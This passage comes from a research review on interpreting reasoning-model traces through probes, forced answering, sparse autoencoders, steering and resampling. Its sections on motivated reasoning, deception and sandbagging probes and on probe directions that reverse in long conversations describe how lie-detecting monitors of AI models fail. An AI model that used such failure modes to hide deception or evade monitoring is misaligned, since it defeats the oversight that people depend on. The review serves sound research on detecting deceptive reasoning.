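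Boppana and colleagues take this as evidence that the steps reflect real uncertainty. In their abstract, they state the result more strongly, writing that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's prediction. But a confident 100-step trace from DeepSeek-R1 would contain about two of them, compared with four or five in an uncertain one. Harder questions could also produce both lower confidence and more reconsidering, even if no single "Wait" marked a change of mind.

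Timing would be better evidence, but the timing results are mixed. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as likely in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as in stretches without one. This pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, where it reversed for GPT-OSS. The results also depended on the shift size and number of steps that Boppana and colleagues chose.

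One of their examples does show the model clearly changing its answer. DeepSeek-R1 had to give the output of a line of Python 3 code, and the probe's confidence in option B rose to 90 per cent while the model reasoned with Python 2 syntax. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction moved to another answer. A model can therefore still make a real revision after a well-calibrated probe has predicted an answer with high confidence.

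Stopping a trace once the probe's confidence passes a threshold can also save computation. On MMLU, stopping DeepSeek-R1 at a threshold of 95 per cent saved 68 per cent of the tokens and kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80 per cent saved half the tokens and also kept 97 per cent of the accuracy. The abstract gives savings of up to 80 per cent on MMLU and 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, presumably at other thresholds. In these tests, the probe's prediction replaces the model's answer, so they show that the prediction is useful whether or not the model had already settled on an answer.

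### From decodable to decided

Boppana and colleagues describe the probe's output as the model's belief, but a probe can predict the model's final answer even if the model has not yet chosen one. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of easy questions correctly. A probe that identifies the correct option will then match the model's final answer about 90 per cent of the time, at any point in the trace. The probe might identify that option from activations that represent facts about the question, before the model has used those facts to choose. The attention probes predicted the answer better than chance while the model was still processing the question.

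As a control, Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored only 28.2 per cent. This shows that the probe cannot predict labels unrelated to the question. A probe trained on real labels could still learn to work out part of the answer itself, and the control doesn't test for this because random labels leave nothing to work out. A stricter test would use questions that the model answers differently in different rollouts. The question's content and difficulty would then be the same in every rollout, so the probe would have to use information in the trace to predict which answer the model gives.

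Another check is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only text. *Why2Speak* (2026), a paper on models that can decline to act, tested how well probes predicted a model's decision at four points in its reasoning. The score was the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Up to three quarters of the way through, the probes scored between 0.64 and 0.68, statistically indistinguishable from the text-only baseline of 0.631. The score rose to 0.976 at the end, but by then the model had written its explanation, so the probe may have detected what the text already stated.

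Forced answering avoids some of these problems because the answer comes from the model itself. However, the answer the model gives when interrupted may differ from the one it had settled on. The added text gives the model a few more forward passes and is off-policy, since the model would not normally stop there. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1, forced answering became less accurate in the second half of the trace, even though the model was getting closer to its answer. Forced answering also understates the importance of a planning sentence that only helps later.

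Steering can test whether the direction a probe has found affects the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) builds such a direction for yes-or-no questions. It takes activations at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", before any reasoning, and subtracts the average for questions the model later answers "no" from the average for those it answers "yes". The order of the options is random, so the direction cannot simply encode the letter A or B. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe at this position reached an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks, and that steering along the probe's direction flipped the answer in more than half of cases. Single-token probes can therefore work well at a fixed position, even though they failed at arbitrary positions in DeepSeek-R1. Steering is better evidence than decoding alone, but changing an answer by steering strongly enough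 does not prove that the model had already chosen one.

In other cases, steering fails even though decoding works. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes that could read the carries in multi-digit addition from the activations of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, but steering along the probes' directions did not control the carries. Addition is a demanding test because changing a carry from 0 to 1 should change the answer in a predictable way. Dalton also patched activations between 64 pairs of problems with opposite carries, and the model never produced the expected answer. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap succeeded in 12.5 per cent of pairs. The model may not use the information that the probes read, or Dalton may have intervened in the wrong place. Dalton used the version of the model trained to write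 shorter answers, so the result may not apply to longer traces.

### Where the answer stabilises

A model that has committed to an answer should keep it as the trace continues. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested this by forcing GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model to answer mathematics, logic and science problems after every sentence of the trace.

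Let $p_i$ be the model's confidence in its forced answer after sentence $i$, $p_0$ its confidence with no reasoning and $p_n$ its confidence after the full trace. The threshold lies halfway between the last two:

$$\tau = p_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_n - p_0)$$

If $p_0$ is 0.2 and $p_n$ is 0.9, the threshold is 0.55. A sentence is labelled "no-guess" if the model's confidence is at or below the threshold. If confidence is higher, the label is "final-guess" when the forced answer matches the final one and "mid-guess" when it doesn't. Unlike the labels in *Reasoning Theater*, these can distinguish an answer the model favours temporarily from its final answer.

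Confidence usually rose in one large jump. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest increase from one sentence to the next was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest increase the commitment boundary. Gemma usually reached it after 13 to 23 per cent of the trace and GPT-OSS-20B after 43 to 68 per cent. Confidence in the final answer stayed above the threshold from then on, even though the models often kept expressing doubt and rechecking their work. Before the boundary, many traces contained mid-guesses, answers that the model later abandoned even though their probability averaged 0.69.

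To check whether the text after the boundary affects the final answer, they changed a fifth of the numbers after it in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on AIME 2025 problems. The answer stayed the same in 95 per cent of runs. When they instead cut the trace at the boundary and changed a fifth of the numbers before it, the answer stayed the same in 61 per cent.

This comparison favours the later text because the model could still read the intact reasoning before the boundary, whereas no intact copy remained in the other condition. Changing half of the numbers after the boundary altered 28 per cent of the answers, which is hard to reconcile with Scalena and colleagues' conclusion that these steps have "little to no influence" on the output. The later text may harm the answer when it is wrong, even if it adds nothing when it is correct.

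Forcing an answer after every sentence takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained attention probes to recognise the three labels from activations. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, stopping when the probe detected a final guess cut token use by 35 to 55 per cent, depending on the model, with little loss of accuracy. In a quarter of Gemma's traces, however, the probe never detected a final guess.

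Scalena and colleagues found that the boundary's position depends more on model family than on task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. The two findings may both be right because they concern different sets of traces. Scalena and colleagues left out every trace in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and those are the traces most likely to look performative in Boppana and colleagues' study.

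### Faithfulness decay

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also looked for a point after which the written steps stop mattering. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Gemma-2-9B, which are instruction-tuned models, not reasoning models. The models had to supply the next closing bracket in a string, draw logical conclusions from made-up facts, or solve school-level mathematics problems. The steps were short and followed a fixed format.

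Ye and colleagues introduced an error into one step, deleted every step after it and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. Their measure, normalised logit difference decay (NLDD), is

$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

Here $LD$ is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the other answers, divided by a constant for each model. If $LD$ falls from 4 to 1, the NLDD is 75, and if it rises from 4 to 6, the NLDD is −50, which means the error made the correct answer more likely. Ye and colleagues include the constant to make models comparable, but it cancels out of the ratio, so any comparability comes from dividing by the clean $LD$.

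On the mathematics problems, the average NLDD was about 96 for Llama and DeepSeek and 61 for Gemma, so their answers depended heavily on the chain of steps. On the logic task, Gemma scored −52.5 but answered 99 per cent of the questions correctly, so it evidently did not need the written steps there.

They define the reasoning horizon as the step, excluding the first, where an error does the most damage. They consistently place it 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the chain and suggest that the steps after it could be removed. The positions below come from the horizons and chain lengths they report.

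| Task | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (8 steps) | 75% | 63% | 75% |
| Brackets (12 steps) | 92% | 92% | 75% |
| Logic (16 steps) | 100% | 100% | 69% |

Only three of the nine values fall in the claimed range, and in two cases the horizon is the last step, which leaves nothing to remove. The position of the peak is also hard to interpret because the design removes the later steps, so the error is always the last thing the model reads before it answers. The error may have the most effect when it looks like a conclusion. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can also mean the earlier steps were already sufficient.

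On the bracket task, a linear probe on Gemma recovered the stack depth (the number of brackets still open) with 82 per cent accuracy, while the model itself scored 0 per cent. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents the structure of the problem but does not use it.

There are simpler explanations. The steps contain phrases such as "stack depth is 2", and the probe read the activation at the end of each step, so it could have recovered a number that the text had just stated. The depth also doesn't determine the answer, because a model can track how many brackets are open without tracking which kind to close next. Ye and colleagues limited the output on this task to 10 tokens, so Gemma may have scored zero because it ran out of space. They also report an NLDD of about 12 for Gemma on the bracket task and say they include only examples that the model answered correctly, so the 0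 per cent presumably comes from a different test. The result illustrates the difference between decoding information from a model and showing that the model uses it, but it is weak evidence about Gemma and even weaker evidence about reasoning models.

### Probing for motivated reasoning

Researchers can also probe for the reason behind an answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied what they call motivated reasoning, in which a model adopts an answer suggested in the prompt and then argues for it as if it had reached it independently. They tested Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode and two ordinary instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B.

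To get labels, Mirtaheri and Belkin asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint. Suppose the hint points to B. The case is labeled motivated if the model answers A without the hint and B with it, resistant if it answers A both times, and aligned if it answers B both times. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly already given, or a tag in the prompt. For the expert and tag hints, they excluded traces that contained words such as "hint" or "expert". Most of their results come from a non-linear probe that reads one activation.

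One probe was trained on the activation just before the model began to reason. It separated motivated from aligned cases about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the complete trace. A probe at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5-nano, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama, though a stronger language model reading the trace might close the gap. When the early probe also had to tell motivated cases from resistant ones, its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82. That could be useful for choosing traces to inspect, but it is too low to settle individual cases.

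Comparing the same question with and without a hint makes these labels more informative than the final answer alone. The early probe could still succeed without detecting any plan to rationalise. A model is probably more likely to follow a hint when it is unsure of the answer, so a probe that detects uncertainty or a difficult question would do better than chance. A probe may also be able to separate motivated from aligned cases just by detecting whether the hint agrees with the option the model already favours.

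Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested whether a probe could recover which option the hint had suggested. In Qwen, with an expert's hint, accuracy at layer 20 was 0.99 at the start of the trace, fell almost to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle and returned to 0.95 near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The hint was still available in the middle of the trace despite the low accuracy there, since later tokens could attend to it. The probe read only one token at a time, and an attention probe might have found the hint throughout.

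### Deception probes on reasoning models

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports that linear probes can detect deception in some models. The models wrote arguments for correct and incorrect answers to factual questions, and the probes were trained to tell the two apart. The probes were 70 to 80 per cent accurate for ordinary Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and over 90 per cent accurate for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. At 1.5 billion parameters, they were no better than chance.

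These probes read only the last token of the argument, and combining information from several tokens made them worse. This is consistent with the success of attention probes, because the end of a finished argument is a natural place to look for its overall purpose. The result shows that linear probes can work on a reasoning model when researchers train them on that model's own text. But the models were instructed to argue for a wrong answer, and Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that this may not capture real deception. The probe may recognise an argument for a false claim but miss a model that misleads its user without being told to.

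Transferring a probe from one kind of deception to another is difficult even in ordinary models. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations as it processed simple facts under instructions to be honest or dishonest, then tested them on ten datasets of deceptive responses. The standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. Probes trained directly on the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained the information that the general probes missed.

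In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on other kinds of deception. Its AUC was 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They then had a language model describe the main directions in the training activations and select those that seemed to represent deception in general. With only these directions, the AUCs rose to 0.881 and 0.662. The original probe had apparently relied on features specific to role-playing.

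Neither study tested a reasoning model, so they don't show whether a probe trained on an ordinary model would work on a long trace. *Caught in the Act* doesn't show this either, because it trained a new probe for each model.

A probe's accuracy can also depend on where in the reasoning it is applied. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) tested probes for misaligned reasoning on a model that reasons in vectors instead of words. Between the first and sixth vector, the number of misaligned cases the probes missed rose from 113 to 437 out of 1,000, while false alarms stayed about the same. The paper attributes this to misaligned cases becoming harder to distinguish from normal ones. In written traces, the meaning of a direction can even reverse as the model generates more text, and a probe that relies on that direction would then give the wrong result with high confidence.

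## Directions and features that change meaning during generation

A probe that works at token 10 of a reasoning trace will still work at token 4,000 only if its direction means the same thing after the model has processed thousands of tokens of its own output. SAE features and steering vectors also rely on directions keeping the same meaning.

Suppose a linear probe scores true statements at 3 and false ones at −3, and a researcher counts any score above 0 as true. The invented scores below show three ways this probe can fail.

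| Where the researcher applies the probe | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Token 10, where it works | 3 | −3 |
| Token 4,000, if the meaning has reversed | −3 | 3 |
| Token 4,000, if the statistics have shifted | 8 | 2 |
| Any token, if training has moved the representation | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the meaning has reversed, false statements now score higher than true ones, so no cut-off helps. If only the statistics have shifted, true statements still score higher, and moving the cut-off from 0 to 5 repairs the probe. In the last row, a researcher fitted the probe on a base model and then applied it to the reasoning model trained from that base model. This probe fails from the first token because it gives true and false statements the same score, though a new probe may find the same information along another direction. Accuracy falls in much the same way in all three cases, so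 the researcher can't tell from the fall alone which repair to try.

### The factuality direction in Gemma 3

The clearest evidence of a reversal comes from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B a set of yes-or-no questions, half of which had "Yes" as the correct answer. They presented each question once with "Yes" filled in and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer word. They then trained a linear probe on 90 per cent of the general questions to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and tested it on the rest. Because they supplied both answers, they could see how the model represents a claim that it would not make itself.

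In a preliminary test, Lampinen and colleagues placed a short exchange before the questions. In it, the user announces that it is opposite day, and the assistant then answers two questions wrongly. After this exchange, the probe rated incorrect answers to new questions as more factual than correct ones. The probe may therefore have tracked which answer the context called for, which in an ordinary prompt is also the true one. To separate the two, they refitted the probe with opposite-day questions in its training data, still labelling the true answers as factual. They used the resulting, more robust direction for the main experiments.

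They summarise each set of questions by a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score before the squeezing function $\sigma$, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ is the other answer. For example, the two invented questions "Is copper a metal?" and "Do chakras show up on X-rays?" have the factual answers yes and no.

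| | Factual answer | Other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, no conversation | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| X-rays, no conversation | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Copper, after a conversation about chakras | 2.5 | −2 | 4.5 |
| X-rays, after a conversation about chakras | −2 | 1.5 | −3.5 |

The margin for both questions together falls from 8 to 1 but stays positive, even though the X-ray question has reversed. General questions and questions about the conversation therefore need separate margins, which is how Lampinen and colleagues report them. The margin also doesn't change when all scores shift equally, but if every score fell by 4, a probe with its cut-off at 0 would start to reject true answers. In one conversation, Lampinen and colleagues saw all the scores drift towards "non-factual" while the order reversed.

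That conversation was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the assistant described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. In both, the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the topic became negative. Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe handled general questions after these conversations, which explains some of that stability. However, the contrast between the two sets of questions appeared in every layer where the probe worked.

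The model's own answers changed along with the scores:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The reversal may mean that the direction changed its meaning, or that it always meant something like "fits what the assistant holds in its present role", which matches the truth only in ordinary prompts. Two results support the second reading. When the prompt was an argument between two models about whether they are conscious, the scores swung back and forth with the speaker. They changed much less after a science-fiction story that the assistant had clearly written as fiction. Lampinen and colleagues also favour role play over a change in the model's beliefs as the explanation. The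 distinction does not matter to someone using the probe as a lie detector, because the probe scores false statements as true in either case.

It made little difference whether Gemma had written the assistant's side of the conversation. Model size mattered more. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change.

The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a different direction, fitted at the token just before the answer, that should make "Yes" more likely when added. It did so when the prompt contained no conversation. After the chakra conversation, adding the same vector made the model more inclined to answer "No" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it still worked as intended, so a researcher who had tested only that case would have wrongly concluded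 that the vector was reliable in long contexts.

Lampinen and colleagues tested a small number of conversations and no long reasoning traces. A trace can also contain a false claim and thousands of tokens that build on it, which might produce a similar reversal. But in a proof by contradiction, the claim is explicitly labeled as an assumption, so this case may be closer to the science-fiction story.

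### The independence assumption in sparse autoencoders

An SAE has no labels that could come apart from the truth, but its training makes an assumption about time. In the usual version, training minimises a sum over tokens:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_{t,j}|\right)$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $\hat{h}_t$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, $f_{t,j}$ is the strength of feature $j$ at that token, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on active features. No term connects one token with another, so shuffling the activations would leave the sum unchanged.

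Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, restate this in terms of probability. Minimising the sum is equivalent to finding the most probable features, given the activations and a prior expectation about features:

$$P(f_1, \dots, f_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda \sum_j |f_{t,j}|}$$

In a product with one factor per token, the features at one token carry no information about the features at the next. All the factors have the same form, so the SAE's expected number of active features is also about the same at token 4,000 as at token 10.

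Lubana and colleagues found neither property in the activations of two language models reading ordinary text. The intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent quantities are needed to describe the activations at a given position, rose steadily with position. Activations also closely resembled earlier ones, to a degree that varied with position. The activations at the previous 500 tokens explained up to 80 per cent of the variance of the current activation. If tokens were independent, they would explain only about 22 per cent by chance in a model such as Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers.

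As the dimension of the activations grows, an SAE's fixed budget of active features can become too small. Suppose the SAE can use at most 50 features per token, and an activation late in the text is a mixture of 80. The SAE must drop or merge some, and which ones it drops can change between two nearly identical activations. A feature could then switch off even though the model still represents what it stood for. Lubana and colleagues prove that such switching must occur if the budget is too small and the reconstruction remains accurate.

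The assumption biases what an SAE learns, but the SAE can still learn a feature that stays active for a whole paragraph because attention has already brought earlier information into $h_t$. Its training just doesn't reward learning such a feature.

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation in two:

$$h_t = p_t + n_t$$

The predictable part $p_t$ comes from an attention step over the earlier activations. An SAE describes the rest, the novel part $n_t$. The penalty applies only to the novel part, so the method assumes independence only for new information. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may also be wrong.

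They trained it on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. Its reconstruction error on web text was 0.139, the same as the best standard SAE's, but its predictable part was more similar to the slowly changing component of the activations (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for standard SAEs). In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable part was similar for tokens from the same event and much less similar across events. Standard SAEs mostly grouped tokens by the word itself.

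Ideally, the predictable part of a reasoning trace would contain the current plan, and the novel part would contain the number just written. Lubana and colleagues used web text, code, stories and short sentences, so it is not known whether this happens on long traces. Even with a map of which tokens belong together, a researcher would still have to work out what the model is representing in each stretch.

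### Measurements on text the model writes

*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) warns against treating activations at generated tokens as an extension of those at the prompt, because the model computes the later activations from a context that it increasingly writes itself. Averaging activations over generated tokens revealed a structure that averaging over prompt tokens did not.

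*Tracing the Traces* (2025) measures how far activations move during a trace. It cuts the trace into segments, averages the activations in each, and defines the drift as the last average minus the first. It also measures the cumulative change, which adds up the sizes of the steps between consecutive averages. If the averages at one layer were the single numbers 0, 3, 1 and 4, the drift would be 4 and the cumulative change would be 3 + 2 + 3 = 8. The paper hypothesizes that activations move more directly towards their end point in traces with correct answers. When drift is large, a probe fitted early in the trace will later be applied to activations unlike those it was fitted on, but the probe's direction may still have the same meaning, since the drift could be perpendicular to it.

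*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) comes closer to that question by tracking the accuracy of probes during generation. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on a factual task but changed continuously on reasoning tasks. On a simple reasoning task it tended to fall, most of all in strong reasoning models. The model may have lost the answer by overthinking, moved it to other tokens (as the failure of linear probes in DeepSeek-R1 would suggest), or stored it along a different direction. A direct test would fit a probe for some fact early in many traces, freeze it, and compare it with a newly fitted probe thousands of tokens later. If the new probe succeeds where the frozen one fails, the information is still present but its direction has changed.

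### Steering a reasoning model

The interpretability company Goodfire trained two SAEs on the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports that the active features differ strongly between the prompt, the trace and the final response. An SAE trained mostly on one of these could therefore describe the others poorly.

Goodfire usually steers a model from the first token of its output. With R1, steering worked only after an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95 per cent of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,". Goodfire also found tokens with unusually large activations near the end of this opening, whereas in other models they appear at the very start of a response. Goodfire hypothesises that R1 processes the stock phrase as part of the prompt, so the response effectively starts several words after the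 point a researcher would pick.

R1 also responded unusually to strong steering. As a researcher strengthens a feature, most models' output focuses increasingly on that feature and then becomes incoherent. For some features, R1's output first returned to what it was without steering, and became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire suggests that the model detects its own confusion and corrects for it. A simpler possibility is that strong steering pushes later layers outside their normal range, as random noise did to an attention head in GPT-2, so they do not treat a very large value as a stronger version of the same feature. Goodfire describes both findings as early observations that it has not yet investigated systematically.

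In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied three smaller models distilled from R1. They had GPT-4o label passages in 500 traces by behaviour, such as backtracking, expressing uncertainty or testing an example. To get a vector for each behaviour, they averaged the activations at the start of its passages, including the token just before, and subtracted the average over all the traces. They used attribution patching to choose the layer. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The other behaviours responded in the same way.

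These results show that a direction can control the style of a trace, but not that the effect lasts over a long trace. Venhoff and colleagues stopped every response at 1,000 tokens, less than a quarter of the average trace length in the experiments by Bogdan and colleagues. Venhoff and colleagues also measured the outcome by having GPT-4o label the text. A vector that only makes the model write "Wait, let me try another approach" would raise this measure whether or not the model then tried one.

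*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) partly addresses the worry that a backtracking vector just represents words like "Wait". It takes its vectors from tokens before the backtracking starts, usually around the beginning of the previous sentence, and these outperformed vectors taken at the backtracking itself. They are less likely to represent only the word "Wait", because the model has not yet written it. But the paper still measured success by the number of backtracking markers in the output.

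### Features that respond to cue words

A feature can separate reasoning from other text by detecting words typical of reasoning. Some methods for finding reasoning features can easily pick features of this kind. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2025) looks for features in DeepSeek-R1 models that correspond to language patterns of uncertainty, exploration and reflection. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) say that this method picks features by how selectively they respond to a list of reasoning words.

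Ma and colleagues explain why sparsity makes the problem worse. Suppose an activation contains a cue such as "Wait" with strength 1, plus the rest of the reasoning. The rest has the same total strength, measured as vector length, but it varies from trace to trace and spreads over 100 directions, with about 0.1 in each. If the sparsity penalty subtracts 0.2 from every feature and sets anything smaller to zero, the SAE keeps the cue at 0.8 and loses nearly all the rest, even though both parts were equally strong and the SAE had a feature for each direction.

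To test real SAEs, Ma and colleagues ranked features by how much more strongly they responded to reasoning text than to ordinary web text, and kept the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted into web text a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features responded. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the reasoning model in the study, 77 per cent responded on one dataset and 59 per cent on the other.

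These percentages include weak responses, and Ma and colleagues counted the strongest effect among several ways of inserting the tokens. When only large effects are counted, the figures for R1-Distill-Llama-8B drop to 46 and 25 per cent, so a few inserted words still activate many of its "reasoning features".

Gemini 3 Pro then examined 248 of the features that had passed this test. For each one, it wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning meant not to activate it. It judged none of the 248 to be a genuine reasoning feature. This standard is very strict, since a single feature must respond to reasoning in any wording and to nothing else. With up to ten rounds of attempts, a capable model might find exceptions for almost any feature, including those that researchers consider well understood. Running the same procedure on a few well-understood features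 would show how much of the result is due to the strictness of the standard.

The texts were also only 64 tokens long, so the test could not cover a feature that becomes active when the model returns to a plan it abandoned 2,000 tokens earlier. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning may be spread over many features, which their tests of individual features would miss.

They also steered Gemma-3-12B, which is not a reasoning model, with its top three features. They describe the effects as minimal changes or degradations, but steering with one feature cut accuracy on GPQA from 37.9 to 13.6 per cent. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent, so the steering probably stopped the model from giving a usable answer. The drop is therefore weak evidence of what the feature represents.

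### When a cue word changes the reasoning

A feature that only detects a word can still matter to reasoning, because the model reads its own output and a word in it can change what the model writes next. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made Olmo-3-7B, an open base model with published training data, begin its responses with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay". Its accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 42 to 78 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a version trained with reinforcement learning.

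Starting a response with "Okay" works because of what followed the word in training. "Okay" opens 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning traces in a late stage of Olmo's training data. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of this data and repeated that stage of training. When its response started with "Chicken", the resulting model reached 37.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 2.4 per cent for a model trained without the replacement. The model trained without the replacement responded to one problem by inventing another about chicken nuggets.

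Wang and colleagues also varied where the cue appeared. They inserted "Okay" at the start of different paragraphs and compared the activations that followed with activations from the training documents.

| Where "Okay" appears | Accuracy | Similarity to reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 or 2 | 69–71% | rises and stays higher for the next 128 tokens |
| Paragraphs 3 to 6 | 23–30% | rises briefly |
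| Nowhere | 38% | baseline |

The same word nearly doubles accuracy at the start of a response but lowers it a few paragraphs later. In both places, the activations initially move towards those of reasoning traces, so a probe or SAE feature measured only over the next few tokens would not distinguish the two cases. A late "Okay" is also off-policy and may interrupt a solution that was going well, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy.

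Even if a model's activations continued to resemble training texts about how to reason, the model might not reason well. When Wang and colleagues started the response with "Problem", the activations moved towards such texts, but accuracy was 6.3 per cent. In one example, the model listed the steps of a solution but never calculated the answer.

### What a reasoning model takes from its base model

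Researchers can reuse probes and SAEs from the base model if training on reasoning leaves most representations in place, and some evidence suggests that it does. Wang and colleagues ran the same responses through Olmo and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. The two models' predictions differed most at the first two tokens and little after that. Reinforcement learning had raised the probability of opening with "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65. The models' activations could still differ, but there is less difference in predictions that a change in activations would need to explain. However, Wang and colleagues found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B. They also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, while commercial reasoning models go through more stages of training.

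Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the idea by building a hybrid. The base model writes the text. A reasoning model reads along, and a classifier on its activations decides which kind of step should come next, such as checking a result. The researchers then add a steering vector for that kind of step to the base model's activations. They measure success by the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the school-level mathematics problems, this is

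$$\frac{63.4 - 37.8}{83.4 - 37.8} = \frac{25.6}{45.6} \approx 56\%$$

The abstract reports that steering 12 per cent of tokens recovered up to 91 per cent of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning models. On GSM8K, the highest recovery was 81.8 per cent, for Qwen2.5-32B, but the gap was only 2.2 percentage points, from 92.6 to 94.8. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 test problems. The gap would then be 11 problems, of which the hybrid recovered 9, and sampling error alone could produce a difference that large. In the smallest pair, the reasoning model scored lower than its base model, so there was no gap to recover. The Llama result is the most informative, and it leaves almost half of the gap unexplained.

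The hybrid also gets more than timing from the reasoning model, because Venhoff and colleagues trained each steering vector to make the base model reproduce sentences that the reasoning model had written. A single vector per kind of step cannot add much new skill, so the base model must already be capable of most of the reasoning. But each vector may carry some information about how to perform a step, as well as when.

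Some kinds of training may change a model's representations more than others. Hu and colleagues cite a circuit analysis by Park and colleagues, in which supervised training and distillation produced many new attention heads that contribute to reasoning, while reinforcement learning activated far fewer. If that holds generally, tools developed on a base model should transfer better to a model trained only with reinforcement learning than to a distilled one. Much of the published work on open reasoning models uses distilled ones, including the experiments by Bogdan and colleagues and both of Venhoff's studies. Before reusing a probe, a researcher can run the base model and the reasoning model over the same finished trace and compare the probe's scores token by token. Because both models read the same text, any difference must come from the training.

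## Measuring what a reasoning step causes by resampling

Resampling measures what a sentence in a reasoning trace causes by having the model rewrite the trace from that sentence onward many times. It was the standard of comparison for receiver heads and attention suppression earlier in this report. Running two models over the same finished trace can show what training changed, but not what a sentence caused, because the text after the sentence stays the same. Resampling requires a way to make the model continue from a chosen text, but no access to activations.

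### Counterfactual importance

To test a sentence $S_i$, Bogdan and colleagues cut the trace just before it and sample 100 rollouts. In each one, the model writes a replacement sentence $T_i$ and continues to a final answer. They compare these with 100 rollouts that keep $S_i$ and continue from just after it. They reuse this second set as the first set when testing the next sentence, so a trace needs about 100 rollouts per sentence.

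Many replacements repeat the original in other words, so they reveal little about what would happen without it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore use an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a vector, and discard every rollout whose replacement has a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more to the original. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is the KL divergence between the two sets of final answers:

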